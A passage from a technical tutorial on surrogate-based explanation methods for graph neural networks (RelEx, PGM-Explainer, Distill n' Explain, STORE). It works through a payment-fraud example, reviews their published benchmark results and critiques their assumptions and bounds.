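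The mask comes in two versions. The sigmoid version gives each edge a value between 0 and 1. To turn these values into a subgraph, the user has to choose a threshold, which is difficult when the values are close together and the correct subgraph isn't known in advance. The Gumbel-softmax version uses smoothed random on/off switches, like those in PGExplainer, and produces a set of edges without a threshold, but it doesn't rank the edges it keeps.

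For the penalty, RelEx can add up the mask values or use a grouped version,

Ψ(M) = Σᵢ √(Σⱼ M(i,j)²)

where each group is one node's row in the table of edges. Two edges at full strength cost 1.4 if they are in the same row and 2 if they are in different rows, so this penalty favours explanations that involve few nodes.

Even with a perfect surrogate, the mask would lose information because, like GNNExplainer's, it doesn't show that B→T lowers the logit. But since the surrogate g is differentiable, one could run integrated gradients on it instead of using a mask, and keep the sign of each edge's effect.

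### More than one explanation

RelEx can also produce several masks for the same prediction. After the first mask, it learns each further mask M_t by minimising

L(Y, g(M_t)) + Ψ(M_t) − α · [H(M_t, M_1) + … + H(M_t, M_(t−1))]

Here H is the cross-entropy between two masks, which is large when they disagree, and α sets how strongly the method rewards disagreement. In one molecule, the atom of interest belonged to both a five-sided and a six-sided ring. The first mask highlighted the five-sided ring, and the second highlighted both rings.

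Different masks can be equally valid, because a prediction may have several sufficient sets of edges. If T takes the maximum of its incoming payments and two payers both send a 3, a mask with either payment supports the prediction. An investigator who saw only the mask with A→T might wrongly conclude that T would not be flagged without A's payment.

Comparing the masks can show which edges the prediction needs. In the original example, three sets of payments keep T above the threshold: A→T alone, A→T with C→A, and all three payments. Every set contains A→T, so the prediction needs that payment. But a large α could push the second mask away from A→T, because the reward for disagreement can outweigh the loss in the prediction. Anyone using this option should run the black box on each mask and discard those that no longer give the predicted class.

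Zhang and colleagues suggest that users can choose the explanation that appeals most from their field's perspective. This is risky in an investigation, because choosing the mask that best fits one's expectations selects for plausibility, and the rejected masks may be just as faithful.

### RelEx's results in 2020

Zhang and colleagues built two synthetic graphs for node classification. TREE-GRID is a binary tree with grids attached by random links, and TREE-BA replaces the grids with random graphs that have a few highly connected nodes. In both, a three-layer GCN learned which kind of structure each node belonged to. The third dataset, MUTAG, has 188 molecules. The table gives the AUC for recovering the planted edges and the infidelity, which measures how badly the scores predict the effect of removing edges (lower is better). Relational Anchors is their adaptation of a method that looks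 for a set of edges sufficient to keep the prediction stable.

| Method | TREE-GRID, AUC | TREE-GRID, infidelity | MUTAG, infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.435 | 0.1199 | 0.0588 |
| Relational Anchors | 0.507 | 0.1110 | 0.0601 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.567 | 0.0885 | 0.0556 |
| RelEx, sigmoid | 0.547 | 0.0893 | 0.0566 |
| RelEx, Gumbel | 0.587 | 0.0884 | 0.0557 |

On TREE-BA, the Gumbel version also came first on both measures. On TREE-GRID, its lead over GNNExplainer was only 0.02 in AUC and 0.0001 in infidelity. On MUTAG, GNNExplainer was slightly ahead, and the sigmoid version trailed GNNExplainer in all three columns.

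An AUC of 0.587 is also weak in itself, since guessing gives 0.5. For a mask of zeros and ones, it could mean that the explainer kept 59% of the planted edges and 41% of the others. As with GNNExplainer on Tree-Cycles, we can't tell from the AUC whether the low score comes from the explainer or from the planted answer.

The gradient's AUC of 0.435 is below chance, perhaps because of how Zhang and colleagues computed it. They took the gradient of the loss, which is negative for an edge that supports the prediction, and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. If the rescaling kept the order, the most helpful edges ranked last. Reversing the ranking would give 0.565, almost the same as GNNExplainer. *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* (2022) found that the AUC of gradients on BA-Shapes could fall anywhere from 0.5 to 1 depending on how one processes them, so a margin of 0.02 means little.

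RelEx has a clearer advantage where GNNExplainer cannot run. Zhang and colleagues tested it on a hinge-loss Markov random field, a non-neural model that applies weighted logical rules. Under these rules, a node tends to share the class of nodes up to three links away. On a graph of trees, grids and random graphs, the sigmoid version of RelEx reached an AUC of 0.708 and the Gumbel version 0.628, compared with 0.522 for Relational Anchors. Their conference poster gives spreads of ±0.172 and ±0.102 respectively, so it is uncertain which version is better. It is also doubtful that the planted structures are the correct explanation, since the rules pass classes along every link, including the random ones between structures.

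*Comprehensible Artificial Intelligence on Knowledge Graphs* (2024) considers this ability to explain non-differentiable models to be RelEx's most important advantage over GNNExplainer. The experiment is also the only one of the four whose black box was not a neural network. On TREE-GRID and TREE-BA, the surrogate's task was easier because both it and the black box were GCNs.

### PGM-Explainer's Bayesian network

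Vu and Thai (2020), in *PGM-Explainer*, chose a surrogate that people can read: a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables with arrows between them and a table of probabilities for each variable given those that point to it. Their method also needs only the black box's outputs, but it perturbs node features and leaves every edge in place:

1. In each sample, select every node with probability p and set the selected nodes' features to the average over all nodes.
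2. Run the GNN. For each node near the target, record two bits: whether the node received average features, and whether its own prediction changed significantly.
3. Test pairs of nodes for statistical dependence. Keep the nodes that depend on the target and the nodes that depend on those.
4. Search for the Bayesian network with the highest score, defined as the log-likelihood of the samples minus (log n)/2 for each parameter, where n is the number of samples.

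Step 3 is meant to keep the target's Markov blanket, the smallest set of variables that, once known, makes all the others uninformative about the target. Vu and Thai prove that the kept nodes contain this set if some Bayesian network exactly captures the dependences among the variables. The proof assumes these dependences are known, but in practice the tests must detect them from a limited number of samples. Vu and Thai used 400 to 4,000, depending on the dataset.

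For the running example, suppose the average feature is 0, p is 1/2, and only a change of class counts as significant. The table gives the probability that T's class changes.

| Account | Features replaced | Features intact |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.75 | 0 |
| A | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The Bayesian network can also represent combinations. When C has the average feature, T keeps its "risky" class only if B also has the average feature and A does not. A linear surrogate cannot express such a condition. In this example, the condition arises because PGM-Explainer records only whether the class changed. It does not reflect a joint effect inside the GNN, whose logit is a plain sum of the three features.

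*GraphLIME* (Huang, Yamada and colleagues, 2020) also fits a nonlinear local surrogate, but this one relates the features of the target's neighbours to the GNN's predictions for them. It returns the most informative features and does not score edges. *Structural Explanations for Graph Neural Networks using HSIC* (2023) extends GraphLIME to nodes. According to *QGraphLIME* (2025), the extended method can select connected groups of nodes or edges that influence the output together.

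### Turning node scores into edge scores

PGM-Explainer scores nodes, so an investigator who wants to know about payments has to convert node scores into payment scores. One simple rule gives each payment its sender's score. If that score is the difference between the two columns above, C→A scores 0.75, A→T scores 0.25 and B→T scores −0.25. This ranks C→A above A→T, but deleting A→T lowers the logit by 3, while deleting C→A lowers it by only 2. The ranking is wrong because replacing A's feature removes only A's own contribution of 1, and C's contribution of 2 still passes through A to T.

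The result also depends on the average. If it were 1 instead of 0, replacing A's feature of 1 with it would change nothing, although deleting A→T would still lower the logit by 3. And if A paid T through two different routes, A's single score could not show how much each one contributed.

Statistical dependence is even further removed from the effect of an edge. Suppose A also pays an account D, which the method examines because it lies two links from T. Replacing A's or C's feature can change the predictions for both D and T, so the two are dependent in the samples even though D sends nothing to T. With enough samples, the search for the best Bayesian network can remove the connection between D and T once it has included A and C, but the pairwise tests alone cannot.

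Vu and Thai measured success by nodes too. On six synthetic graphs, PGM-Explainer returned as many nodes as the planted structure contained, and between 88% and 97% of them were correct. When they ran GNNExplainer's default code, 61% to 86% were correct. The largest gap, 95% against 61%, was on a graph where no single neighbour reveals a node's role, which supports the case for modelling joint effects.

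Vu and Thai also list GNNExplainer's originally published results, which are much closer to PGM-Explainer's (0.948 against 0.954 on one graph and 0.875 against 0.878 on another). But those published results match the edge-level AUCs given earlier for Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid, so they don't measure the share of correct nodes.

Two further tests used networks of 3,783 and 5,881 Bitcoin traders who rate how far they trust each other. An account in an explanation counted as wrong if it had not rated the target or had rated it negatively. Among the top three accounts, PGM-Explainer's precision was 0.873 and 0.833 on the two networks, while GNNExplainer's was 0.375 and 0.385. This scoring rule makes sense when the GNN classifies the target as trustworthy, but when it classifies the target as untrustworthy, a negative rating could easily be the reason, and the rule would still count it as an error.

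### Three sources of error

With RelEx, a second explainer sits on top of the surrogate, so an error can enter at the sampling, at the fit or at the search for a mask. The following bound shows what a good fit would have to achieve. Let J_f and J_g be the two objectives above, and suppose that they differ by at most δ on every mask. If M_f is the best mask for the black box and M_g the best for the surrogate, then

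J_f(M_g) ≤ J_g(M_g) + δ ≤ J_g(M_f) + δ ≤ J_f(M_f) + 2δ

The surrogate's best mask is therefore at most 2δ worse than the true best. However, training does not control δ, because it reduces the average error on the sampled subgraphs, while δ is the largest error on any mask. The search may also favor masks for which the surrogate's prediction is confident but wrong, because these have a low J_g.

Another problem with the sigmoid version is that RelEx trains the surrogate GCN on whole edges and then feeds it fractional ones, which may make its predictions inaccurate.

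Some of these errors take little computation to detect. Comparing g with the black box on subgraphs held back from training tests how well g fits. Running the black box once on the final subgraph shows whether those edges support the prediction. Neither check would reveal a second, equally good explanation, so it is also worth repeating the procedure with new samples.

*Improving the quality of rule-based GNN explanations* raises a different concern, that users tend to apply a local explanation outside the neighbourhood it came from. A surrogate fitted around T can't be relied on to explain the prediction for another account, even if the same accounts pay both.

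### When the extra cost is worth it

Later comparisons give little reason to use these methods by default. *BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022) compared nine explainers, including PGM-Explainer but not RelEx, on six datasets and found no clear winner. To compare nodes with edges, it split each of GNNExplainer's edge scores equally between the edge's two nodes, another conversion that can affect the ranking. In *Distill n' Explain* (2023), a simpler surrogate fitted to the whole graph matched or beat PGM-Explainer, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer on five of six synthetic datasets, measured by how well the GNN's accuracy held up when given only the explanation.

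Black-box access can make explanations worse as well as slower to compute. *Database Views as Explanations for Relational Deep Learning* (Rissaki, Fountalis and colleagues, 2026) explains GNNs that make predictions from relational databases. Learning masks through the network was faster than the black-box alternatives and gave better explanations in most cases. The explanations were database queries and the alternatives were simple heuristics, so this is only indirect evidence about RelEx.

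RelEx requires many runs of the black box, then a new GCN and a new mask search for every target node. If the network's gradients are available, a user can learn a mask or compute integrated gradients on the network itself and avoid two of the three sources of error. RelEx is therefore worth considering when the model returns only outputs or is not differentiable, the neighbourhood is too large to test exhaustively, and a linear surrogate visibly fails on held-back subgraphs. The extra computation is easier to justify if the investigator has many questions about the same account, because they can use the fitted surrogate to answer each one without calling the vendor's model again.

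## Fitting one surrogate network to the whole graph: distillation and robust retraining

RelEx trains a new surrogate for every target node. A bank with thousands of flagged accounts can instead train one surrogate on the network's predictions for all accounts and use it for every explanation. Distill n' Explain (DnX), a 2023 method, does this with a linear surrogate. Once the surrogate is fitted, calculating its scores takes almost no computation. A later method, STORE, keeps the surrogate as complex as the original network but retrains it to handle the fractional edge weights that learned masks produce.

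### Distilling a network into a linear one

Distillation means training one model to reproduce another model's outputs. DnX distils a GNN into a simple graph convolution, which *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) describes as a fixed smoothing step followed by logistic regression:

g = softmax(S^L · X · Θ)

X has one row of features per node, and S is the matrix of GCN coefficients, 1/√(d(u)·d(v)), including one for each node's link to itself. Multiplying X by S^L spreads the features over L steps, as L layers would. Only Θ is trained, so S^L · X needs to be computed only once.

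DnX chooses Θ to minimize the difference between the surrogate's class probabilities and the network's, summed over all nodes. From the network, DnX needs only one prediction per node on the intact graph. It uses no gradients and never runs the network on a masked copy of the graph, whereas GNNShap used at least 10,000 masks per node in its main tests. A bank could therefore fit the surrogate to a vendor's list of risk scores, provided it also has the graph and the features.

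Since the surrogate is linear, the logits of a target v are a sum with one term per node:

z(v) = Σ t(u), where t(u) = S^L(v,u) · x(u) · Θ

DnX turns these terms into scores with a small optimisation problem. It gives each node a weight E(u), requires the weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1, and minimises

‖ Σ E(u)·t(u) − z(v) ‖²

Without the limit on the total weight, giving every node a weight of 1 would reproduce the logits perfectly but explain nothing. The problem is convex, so any locally best solution is also globally best.

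FastDnX skips the optimisation and scores each node by the dot product t(u) · z(v), leaving out any constant in z(v). The score is positive if the node's term points in the same direction as the total. With several classes, the score mixes all the logits. To explain one class, one can use that class's entry of t(u) instead.

The network in the running example already has this linear form. T's logit is −0.5 plus 1 from A, 2 from C and −1 from B, so a perfect surrogate would have the same terms. The total without the constant is 2, and FastDnX gives A a score of 2, C a score of 4 and B a score of −2. DnX gives C a weight of 1 and the other two accounts 0, because C's term alone equals the total. This explanation is sufficient in the surrogate, but it omits B's opposing effect and A, without which nothing from C would reach T.

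### Averaging two node scores into an edge score

Both versions score nodes. To compare them with edge explainers, DnX's developers gave each edge the sum of its two endpoints' scores. For methods including PGM-Explainer and GraphSVX, Akkas used the average, which ranks edges in the same order.

We use the three terms above as node scores and give T a score of 0, because T's own number does not enter its logit. The table also includes the payment B→C from the first section, although a two-layer network cannot use it.

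| Edge | Average of the two node scores | Fall in the logit when the edge is removed |
|---|---|---|
| C→A | 1.5 | 2 |
| A→T | 0.5 | 3 |
| B→C | 0.5 | 0 |
| B→T | −0.5 | −1 |

The most important payment ties with one that has no effect. Dropping idle edges first would remove B→C, but C→A would still rank above A→T.

Averaging also ignores direction, so a payment from A to C would get the same score as one from C to A. It even forces edge scores to be related in ways that don't depend on the network's behavior. Suppose A and B both pay T and another account, U. The scores of A→T and B→U must add up to the same total as those of A→U and B→T, since both pairs contain the same four accounts. If the network relied on the first pair and ignored the second, no set of node scores could represent that difference.

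The reverse conversion loses information too. DnX's developers tested all the methods on both units, and for a GCN on the synthetic graph BA-Community the order changed completely:

| Method | Scores originally | Accuracy for nodes | AUC for edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | edges | 64.7% | 0.711 |
| PGExplainer | edges | 70.6% | 0.999 |
| PGM-Explainer | nodes | 92.2% | 0.530 |
| DnX | nodes | 94.6% | 0.875 |
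| FastDnX | nodes | 95.4% | 0.930 |

PGExplainer ranks fourth on nodes and first on edges. PGM-Explainer ranks third on nodes but is barely better than guessing on edges. Nodes and edges are scored with different measures, so the scores can't be compared directly, but a method's rank should not change this much if converting between nodes and edges preserved what the method had found.

Scores can still perform well after conversion. In Akkas's tests, PGM-Explainer's averaged scores had higher fidelity+ than GNNExplainer's original edge scores on all six graphs. *Shapley-Value-Based Graph Sparsification for GNN Inference* nevertheless attributes GraphSVX's weaker edge-pruning results to averaging. It averaged FastDnX's scores the same way, and FastDnX did not stand out from the other methods that GNNShap beat.

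### Exact contributions per edge and layer

A linear surrogate does not have to go through node scores. He and Mishne prove that in a linear GNN every edge has an exact contribution in each layer. For DnX's surrogate, the contribution of the edge u→w in layer ℓ to the logits of target v is

C(u→w, ℓ) = S^(L−ℓ)(v,w) · S(w,u) · [S^(ℓ−1) · X · Θ](u)

The first factor is the share of w's value that reaches v in the remaining layers, the middle factor is the coefficient on the message from u to w, and the last factor is what u has collected before layer ℓ. Within any one layer, the contributions add up to the full logits. This is because the output is a sum over all L-step paths that end at the target, and each path uses exactly one edge in layer ℓ. Grouping the paths by that edge therefore counts every path once.

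In the running example, all the coefficients are 1. An account's own number also passes through the first layer, and the table shows this as an edge from the account to itself.

| Layer | Edge | What it carries | Share that reaches T | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C→A | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | A→A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | B→B | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | A→T | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | B→T | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The edge effects in each layer sum to 2, and adding the constant gives the logit of 1.5. A→T now has its correct effect of 3, and an edge such as B→C gets 0 because nothing it carries reaches T by the final layer.

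Removing several edges within one layer changes the logit by exactly the sum of their contributions. Contributions from different layers can't be added this way, because C's 2 points pass through both C→A and A→T and would be counted twice. An explanation of the total should therefore use one layer at a time.

If an edge carries messages in several layers, the sum of its contributions gives the effect of suppressing it in all of them, as long as no path uses the edge twice. With two layers, no path can use a payment twice. This analysis keeps S fixed, so it describes suppressing messages rather than deleting the edge from the graph.

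He and Mishne also use the paths directly. In the running example, the path from C through A to T contributes 2, A's own number adds 1 and B's subtracts 1. An investigator may find "C's money reached T through A" more useful than two separate edge scores. On the infection dataset, their search for the strongest path found the true infection path in 99.07% of cases, compared with 91.12% for an earlier approximate search. The two searches took about the same time.

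That test used a nonlinear network, where the contributions no longer have to add up to the logit. He and Mishne recover the sum only on average, by making the strong assumption that every unit in the network is active independently and with the same probability. In a linear surrogate, the contributions add up exactly to the surrogate's own logit, so how well they explain the original network depends on how closely the surrogate fits it.

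### DnX's results

DnX's developers tested it on six synthetic graphs and the two networks of Bitcoin traders that Vu and Thai had used. They trained three-layer GNNs and distilled each into a surrogate with three smoothing steps. When the GNN was a GCN, the surrogate predicted the same class as the GCN for 86.6% (BA-Community) to 99.9% (BA-Grids) of nodes in the synthetic graphs, and for 90.4% and 89.1% in the Bitcoin networks. Distillation took between 3 and 32 seconds.

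The surrogate and the network therefore disagreed on the class of about one trader in ten. FastDnX would still return scores for such a trader, but they would explain a prediction the network did not make. Before using the scores for a flagged account, one should at least check that the surrogate flags it too.

The next table gives the percentage of correct accounts among the three with the highest scores. Vu and Thai considered only a trader's direct neighbours as candidates, although a three-layer network can use accounts up to three steps away. DnX's developers therefore ran the test twice, once with only direct neighbours as candidates and once with all accounts within three steps.

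| Method | Bitcoin-Alpha, neighbours only | Bitcoin-Alpha, three steps | Bitcoin-OTC, neighbours only | Bitcoin-OTC, three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 86.3 | 80.1 | 83.3 | 82.4 |
| PGExplainer | 83.5 | 81.5 | 79.9 | 78.5 |
| PGM-Explainer | 87.3 | 67.0 | 83.3 | 63.0 |
| DnX | 92.2 | 95.8 | 89.4 | 94.8 |
| FastDnX | 89.4 | 89.8 | 87.7 | 88.0 |

DnX scores highest throughout, and it is more than 12 points ahead of the three older methods when all candidates count. But GNNExplainer's results are a reason to treat such gaps with caution. With direct neighbours only, Vu and Thai had reported 0.375 and 0.385 for it, less than half the figures here, although their figures for PGM-Explainer match exactly. How one runs a baseline and converts its edge scores to node scores can evidently matter more than which method one chooses. The gap is also narrower on edges, where FastDnX had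 AUCs of 0.973 and 0.991 on the two networks and GNNExplainer had 0.940 and 0.973.

The methods differ even less on tests of faithfulness. On the citation networks Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, DnX's developers measured how much the GNN's accuracy fell when it classified nodes from the explanation alone. With GNNExplainer, DnX and FastDnX, accuracy changed by at most 1.5 percentage points at each of three explanation sizes.

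FastDnX's clearest advantage is speed. It was more than 40,000 times as fast as PGM-Explainer on the Bitcoin networks and about 100 times as fast as the other two baselines. These figures divide the distillation time among all the nodes explained. Someone who wants to explain a single flagged account has to wait for the whole distillation, about half a minute on the Bitcoin networks, and would get an answer sooner from occlusion or a gradient.

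### A score that ignores the network

Distillation worked worst on BA-Community, yet DnX and FastDnX beat every other method there at finding the correct nodes. DnX's developers found that the surrogate confused many of the classes within the planted shapes but almost always recognised the nodes outside them. This was enough to do well because the test only requires finding nodes inside the shapes. A surrogate could therefore predict different classes from the network for the nodes being explained and still get the best score.

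They then tried a score that uses no node features, trained weights or predictions. It rates node j's importance for node i by entry (i,j) of S³, which depends only on the number of short routes between the two nodes and the degrees of the nodes along those routes.

| Dataset | Score from S³ | FastDnX | Best of the three older methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-House | 99.9% | 99.6% | 97.9% |
| BA-Community | 98.1% | 95.4% | 92.2% |
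| BA-Grids | 99.9% | 93.9% | 89.2% |
| Tree-Cycles | 95.9% | 87.3% | 94.1% |
| Tree-Grids | 90.4% | 85.0% | 86.8% |
| BA-Bottle | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.2% |

The score from S³ does best on all six graphs. It would be the same for a well-trained network, a badly trained one and one with random weights, so it can't reflect anything a network has learned. On four of the graphs, the planted nodes and the others have almost entirely different numbers of links, so any method that responds to the number of links will find the planted nodes.

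Two datasets that other researchers had designed as better tests had the same problem. On Negative Evidence, the task with red and blue nodes described earlier, the score from S² reached 99.6% and FastDnX reached 99.5%. On the other dataset, the score from S² reached 93.0% and FastDnX reached 94.0%.

In the running example, the equivalent score is 1 for A, B and C, because each account has one route to T. The score can't show that B lowers the risk, or that C matters more than A. FastDnX can show both, because it multiplies these route weights by what each node's features contribute. Doing so hardly improves its results on the synthetic benchmarks, so DnX's good results there are weak evidence that distillation preserves how a network reaches its predictions. The same applies to the results of PGM-Explainer and any other method tested on these graphs.

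### The bound and its hidden condition

DnX comes with a theorem that links the quality of the distillation to the faithfulness of the explanation. Let f be the network, g the surrogate, G the target's neighbourhood and G_E the same neighbourhood after applying the explanation. The quantity of interest is how far the network's class probabilities move when it sees only the explanation. By the triangle inequality,

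‖f(G) − f(G_E)‖ ≤ ‖f(G) − g(G)‖ + ‖g(G) − g(G_E)‖ + ‖g(G_E) − f(G_E)‖

The middle term concerns only the surrogate. The theorem bounds it by γ·‖Δ‖, where Δ is the change that the explanation makes to the target's row of S^L, and γ depends on the features and on Θ. If the surrogate's error is at most α, the other two terms add at most 2α:

‖f(G) − f(G_E)‖ ≤ γ·‖Δ‖ + 2α

(The full statement averages both sides over G and several copies with noise added to the features.)

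The condition on α is harder to meet than the name "distillation error" suggests. The first term compares the two models on the intact graph, where DnX trains the surrogate, and the third compares them on the masked graph. The proof in the appendix replaces both terms with α, so α must also cover the error on masked graphs, which the training doesn't control. The reported agreement of 86.6% to 99.9% doesn't measure α, because it covers only intact graphs and counts matching classes instead of measuring the distance between probabilities.

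A bad surrogate for the running example shows what can go wrong:

g = −0.5 + 2·gBT

On the intact graph, this gives 1.5, exactly the network's logit. But the surrogate attributes the whole prediction to B→T, the only payment that lowers the network's logit.

| Payments present | Network's logit | Surrogate's logit |
|---|---|---|
| all three | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| only B→T | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| all except B→T | 2.5 | −0.5 |

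Suppose the explanation is B→T alone. The surrogate's output does not change when it is given only this edge, and the two models agree on the intact graph, so the first two terms are both 0. If we took α from the intact graph, it would also be 0, and the bound would imply that the explanation is perfectly faithful. But the network's probability of "risky" falls from 0.82 to 0.18. An α that also covers the masked graph must be at least 0.64 in probability. The bound then holds but allows a change of 1.27, which is uninformative because a probability cannot change by more than 1.

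A real distillation has to fit many accounts at once, which rules out many surrogates like this one. Some accounts will have received a payment from someone like B but none from anyone like A, and the surrogate's error would show on those accounts. But if accounts like A and B nearly always pay the same people, the intact graph provides little evidence for separating their effects.

One can test for this by masking a few hundred neighbourhoods, running both models on them and comparing the probabilities. DnX then no longer avoids masked runs entirely, but a few hundred for the whole graph is still far fewer than thousands per account. If the two models disagree on the masked graphs, one could add those graphs to the surrogate's training data.

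### Why learned masks need a different surrogate

A surrogate for GNNExplainer or PGExplainer must handle another kind of unfamiliar input, the fractional edge weights in their masks. The penalty on large explanations pushes most of these weights towards 0, whereas every edge usually had a weight of 1 in training. The search then follows gradients computed on inputs for which the network may behave erratically.

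*Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* measured this on BA-2motifs, where each graph contains either a "house" or a five-node ring and the network must predict which. The paper gave one weight to the edges of the planted shape and another to all other edges, and varied both. A GCN trained on ordinary graphs was accurate only when both weights were close to 1. It misclassified one graph when the shape's edges had weight 0.9 and the others 0.3, which are roughly the weights a good explanation would have halfway through the search.

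STORE, the method that the paper proposes, trains a surrogate that has seen such weights:

1. Train an explainer, such as PGExplainer, on the original network. Keep the top 90% of the edges in each training graph as a generous first explanation.
2. Copy each graph and draw new edge weights at random. Edges in the explanation get weights from a bell curve with a higher centre, and the other edges get weights from one with a lower centre.
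3. Train a surrogate GNN on both the original and the reweighted graphs.
4. Train the explainer again, this time on the surrogate. Repeat from step 2, keeping 70% of the edges in the second round and 50% in the third.

Starting with large explanations keeps the first masks close to the graphs that the network knows. The user chooses the distance Δμ between the two centres, and STORE sets the width σ of both curves so that a draw from the lower one exceeds a draw from the higher one only once in a thousand times:

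σ = Δμ / (√2 · 3.09)

For a distance of 0.4, σ is about 0.09. STORE also keeps both centres at least 2σ from 0 and 1, so the lower centre falls between 0.18 and 0.42 and the higher one between 0.58 and 0.82.

This method requires the original network's gradients for the first explainer and the training graphs with their labels for the surrogate, so unlike DnX, it is not a black-box method.

### What STORE's surrogate agrees with

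In step 3, STORE trains the surrogate on the true labels instead of the original network's outputs, so this is retraining rather than distillation. Where the original network makes a mistake, the training pushes the surrogate to disagree with it. If T were an honest account that the network had wrongly flagged, the surrogate would ideally not flag T, so it couldn't explain why the network did. Training the surrogate on the network's own predictions would be a simple way to avoid this.

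The paper checks the agreement on ordinary, unweighted test graphs. MUTAG and Fluoride-Carbonyl are datasets of molecules.

| | BA-2motifs | MUTAG | Fluoride-Carbonyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original network | 93.4% | 77.1% | 75.0% |
| Accuracy, surrogate | 92.6% | 78.6% | 75.2% |
| Same predicted class | 93.5% | 80.3% | 82.8% |
| Same class if their errors were unrelated | 87.0% | 65.5% | 62.6% |
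| Overlap of the top-ranked edges | 89.7% | 76.8% | 84.4% |

The two models are nearly equally accurate, but they predict different classes for almost one molecule in five. Their rate of agreement is about halfway between what unrelated errors would produce and full agreement. The paper concludes that the surrogate largely preserves the original network's decisions. That seems fair on average, but it gives little assurance to someone who needs an explanation for one particular prediction.

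The overlap of the top-ranked edges is harder to interpret because it depends on how many edges each explanation keeps. If each kept half of the edges, two random selections would overlap by 50% on average.

### Better explanations or a better network?

Adding STORE to an explainer raised its AUC for finding the planted or chemically known edges in 46 of 50 comparisons, which covered five explainers and five datasets, with both a GCN and a GIN. The table gives the results for two of the explainers with a GCN.

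| Dataset | GNNExplainer | with STORE | PGExplainer | with STORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2motifs | 0.515 | 0.528 | 0.672 | 0.758 |
| MUTAG | 0.707 | 0.720 | 0.533 | 0.774 |
| Benzene | 0.604 | 0.595 | 0.541 | 0.662 |
| Alkane-Carbonyl | 0.650 | 0.686 | 0.778 | 0.801 |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl | 0.640 | 0.647 | 0.784 | 0.802 |

Each number is an average over ten runs, each with a newly trained network. The results varied widely between runs. For example, PGExplainer's AUC on BA-2motifs had a standard deviation of 0.326 without STORE, nearly four times the gain from using STORE. Any single row is weak evidence, but 46 gains out of 50 are unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the improvement came in the first round, which on two of three datasets took about as long as training the original network and explainer.

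It is less clear what has improved. On MUTAG, the original GCN stayed accurate even when the edges of the known explanation had low weights and the rest had high ones. According to the paper, the network may have been using the background of the molecules as a shortcut. After retraining, the surrogate did better with the explanation edges alone, having learned to focus on them, according to the paper. If so, the surrogate's explanations may match the known answer better because the surrogate itself relies more on those edges than the original network did. A faithful explanation of the original network would have pointed to the background and received a lower AUC.

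One of the paper's own comparisons supports this reading. It replaced the two bell curves with completely random weights between 0 and 1, which also accustoms the surrogate to fractional weights but does not favour any edges. PGExplainer's AUC was then 0.631 on BA-2motifs, 0.513 on MUTAG and 0.763 on Fluoride-Carbonyl, lower in all three cases than with no retraining at all. If unfamiliar weights were the whole problem, random ones should have helped at least a little. The gains appeared only when the training emphasised the edges that an explainer had already picked. (The spread between runs was again large, up to 0.28, so this is a hint and not a proof.)

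The paper also reports fidelity scores, which don't depend on a known answer. These improved on all the datasets tested, but often by only 0.002 or 0.003. The largest change was on MUTAG, where the loss from keeping only the explanation fell from 0.063 to 0.041.

### The shared-explanation proposition

The paper proves that, for tasks with two classes and under three assumptions, the surrogate and the original network have the same explanation with probability 1. It uses this result to justify explaining the surrogate instead of the original.

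**Stability.** Adding edges to a graph must never change its explanation. This assumption fails whenever added edges can count against a class. Suppose the true labels followed the rule in the running example. With A→T alone, the logit is 0.5, and A→T explains why T is risky. Adding B→T lowers the logit to −0.5, so T is no longer risky, but under the assumption A→T would also have to explain why T is not risky.

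**Uniqueness.** Each graph must have only one valid explanation. A T that takes the maximum of two equal payments has two.

**Accuracy.** The guarantee requires both networks to have an error rate close to the lowest any classifier could achieve, and it becomes tight only as that lowest rate approaches 0. The GCNs in the agreement tests misclassified about a quarter of the molecules, so either they were far from the optimum or the task has a high unavoidable error. The guarantee is loose in both cases.

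Together, these assumptions amount to assuming that a sufficiently accurate network must use the right edges. In fraud detection, whether it does is one of the things people need an explanation to check. The proof also has a gap, because it defines uniqueness for explanations of the true labels but then applies it to explanations of each network's predictions, which another set of edges might explain equally well.

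### From whole graphs to single accounts

STORE has been tested only on classifying whole graphs, and the paper leaves node classification to future work. Extending it to nodes is not trivial, because the same edge in a payment graph can matter for one account and not for another. C→A may belong to the explanation for T but not to the one for a different account that A also pays. A single reweighted copy of the graph would have to give that edge both a high and a low weight. One solution would be to cut out each target's computation graph and reweight it separately, but this would require many more training graphs.

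For many questions about a flagged account, it is simpler to use occlusion or GNNShap. Both remove whole edges and never give the network fractional weights, so they don't need a surrogate that can handle fractional weights.

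## Testing whether the edge scores are faithful

A surrogate's edge scores may be unfaithful because the surrogate doesn't reproduce the network's predictions, or because the edges shown to the reader don't represent the surrogate. A reviewer should test these separately, because fixing a poor fit means using more masks or a richer surrogate, while fixing a poor summary means showing more edges or their signs.

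Let G be the real graph and S the reported edges. As in the distillation bound of the previous section, the network's loss when it is given only S has three parts: the surrogate's error on G, the change in the surrogate's output from G to S, and the surrogate's error on S. Suppose an explanation of T, taken from the Shapley surrogate of the running example, reports only A→T. The surrogate gives 1.5 for both G and S, so the loss doesn't appear in its output, but the network gives 0.5 for S. The three parts are 0, 0 and 1, so all of the error comes from the surrogate's fit on S.

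### Fit on masks the surrogate has not seen

To measure the fit, draw new masks after fitting, run the network on them and compute the share of variance that the surrogate explains:

R² = 1 − Σ[f(m) − g(m)]² / Σ[f(m) − average of f]²

A surrogate scores 100% if it is perfect, 0% if it does only as well as always predicting the average, and below 0% if it does worse.

The masks used to fit the surrogate are unsuitable for testing whether its edge scores are faithful. A linear surrogate for 30 edges has 31 coefficients, so it can usually match 31 masks perfectly and still be wrong about the rest. Holding out some of the sampled masks at random isn't quite safe either, because GNNShap allows duplicates, and the same mask can appear in both the fitting and test sets. It is better to remove from the test set every mask that was used for fitting.

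The running example has only eight masks, too few to hold any out for testing, but we can compute the fit over all of them. The table compares three linear surrogates. "Occlusion" uses the three occlusion scores as coefficients and matches the network on the real graph.

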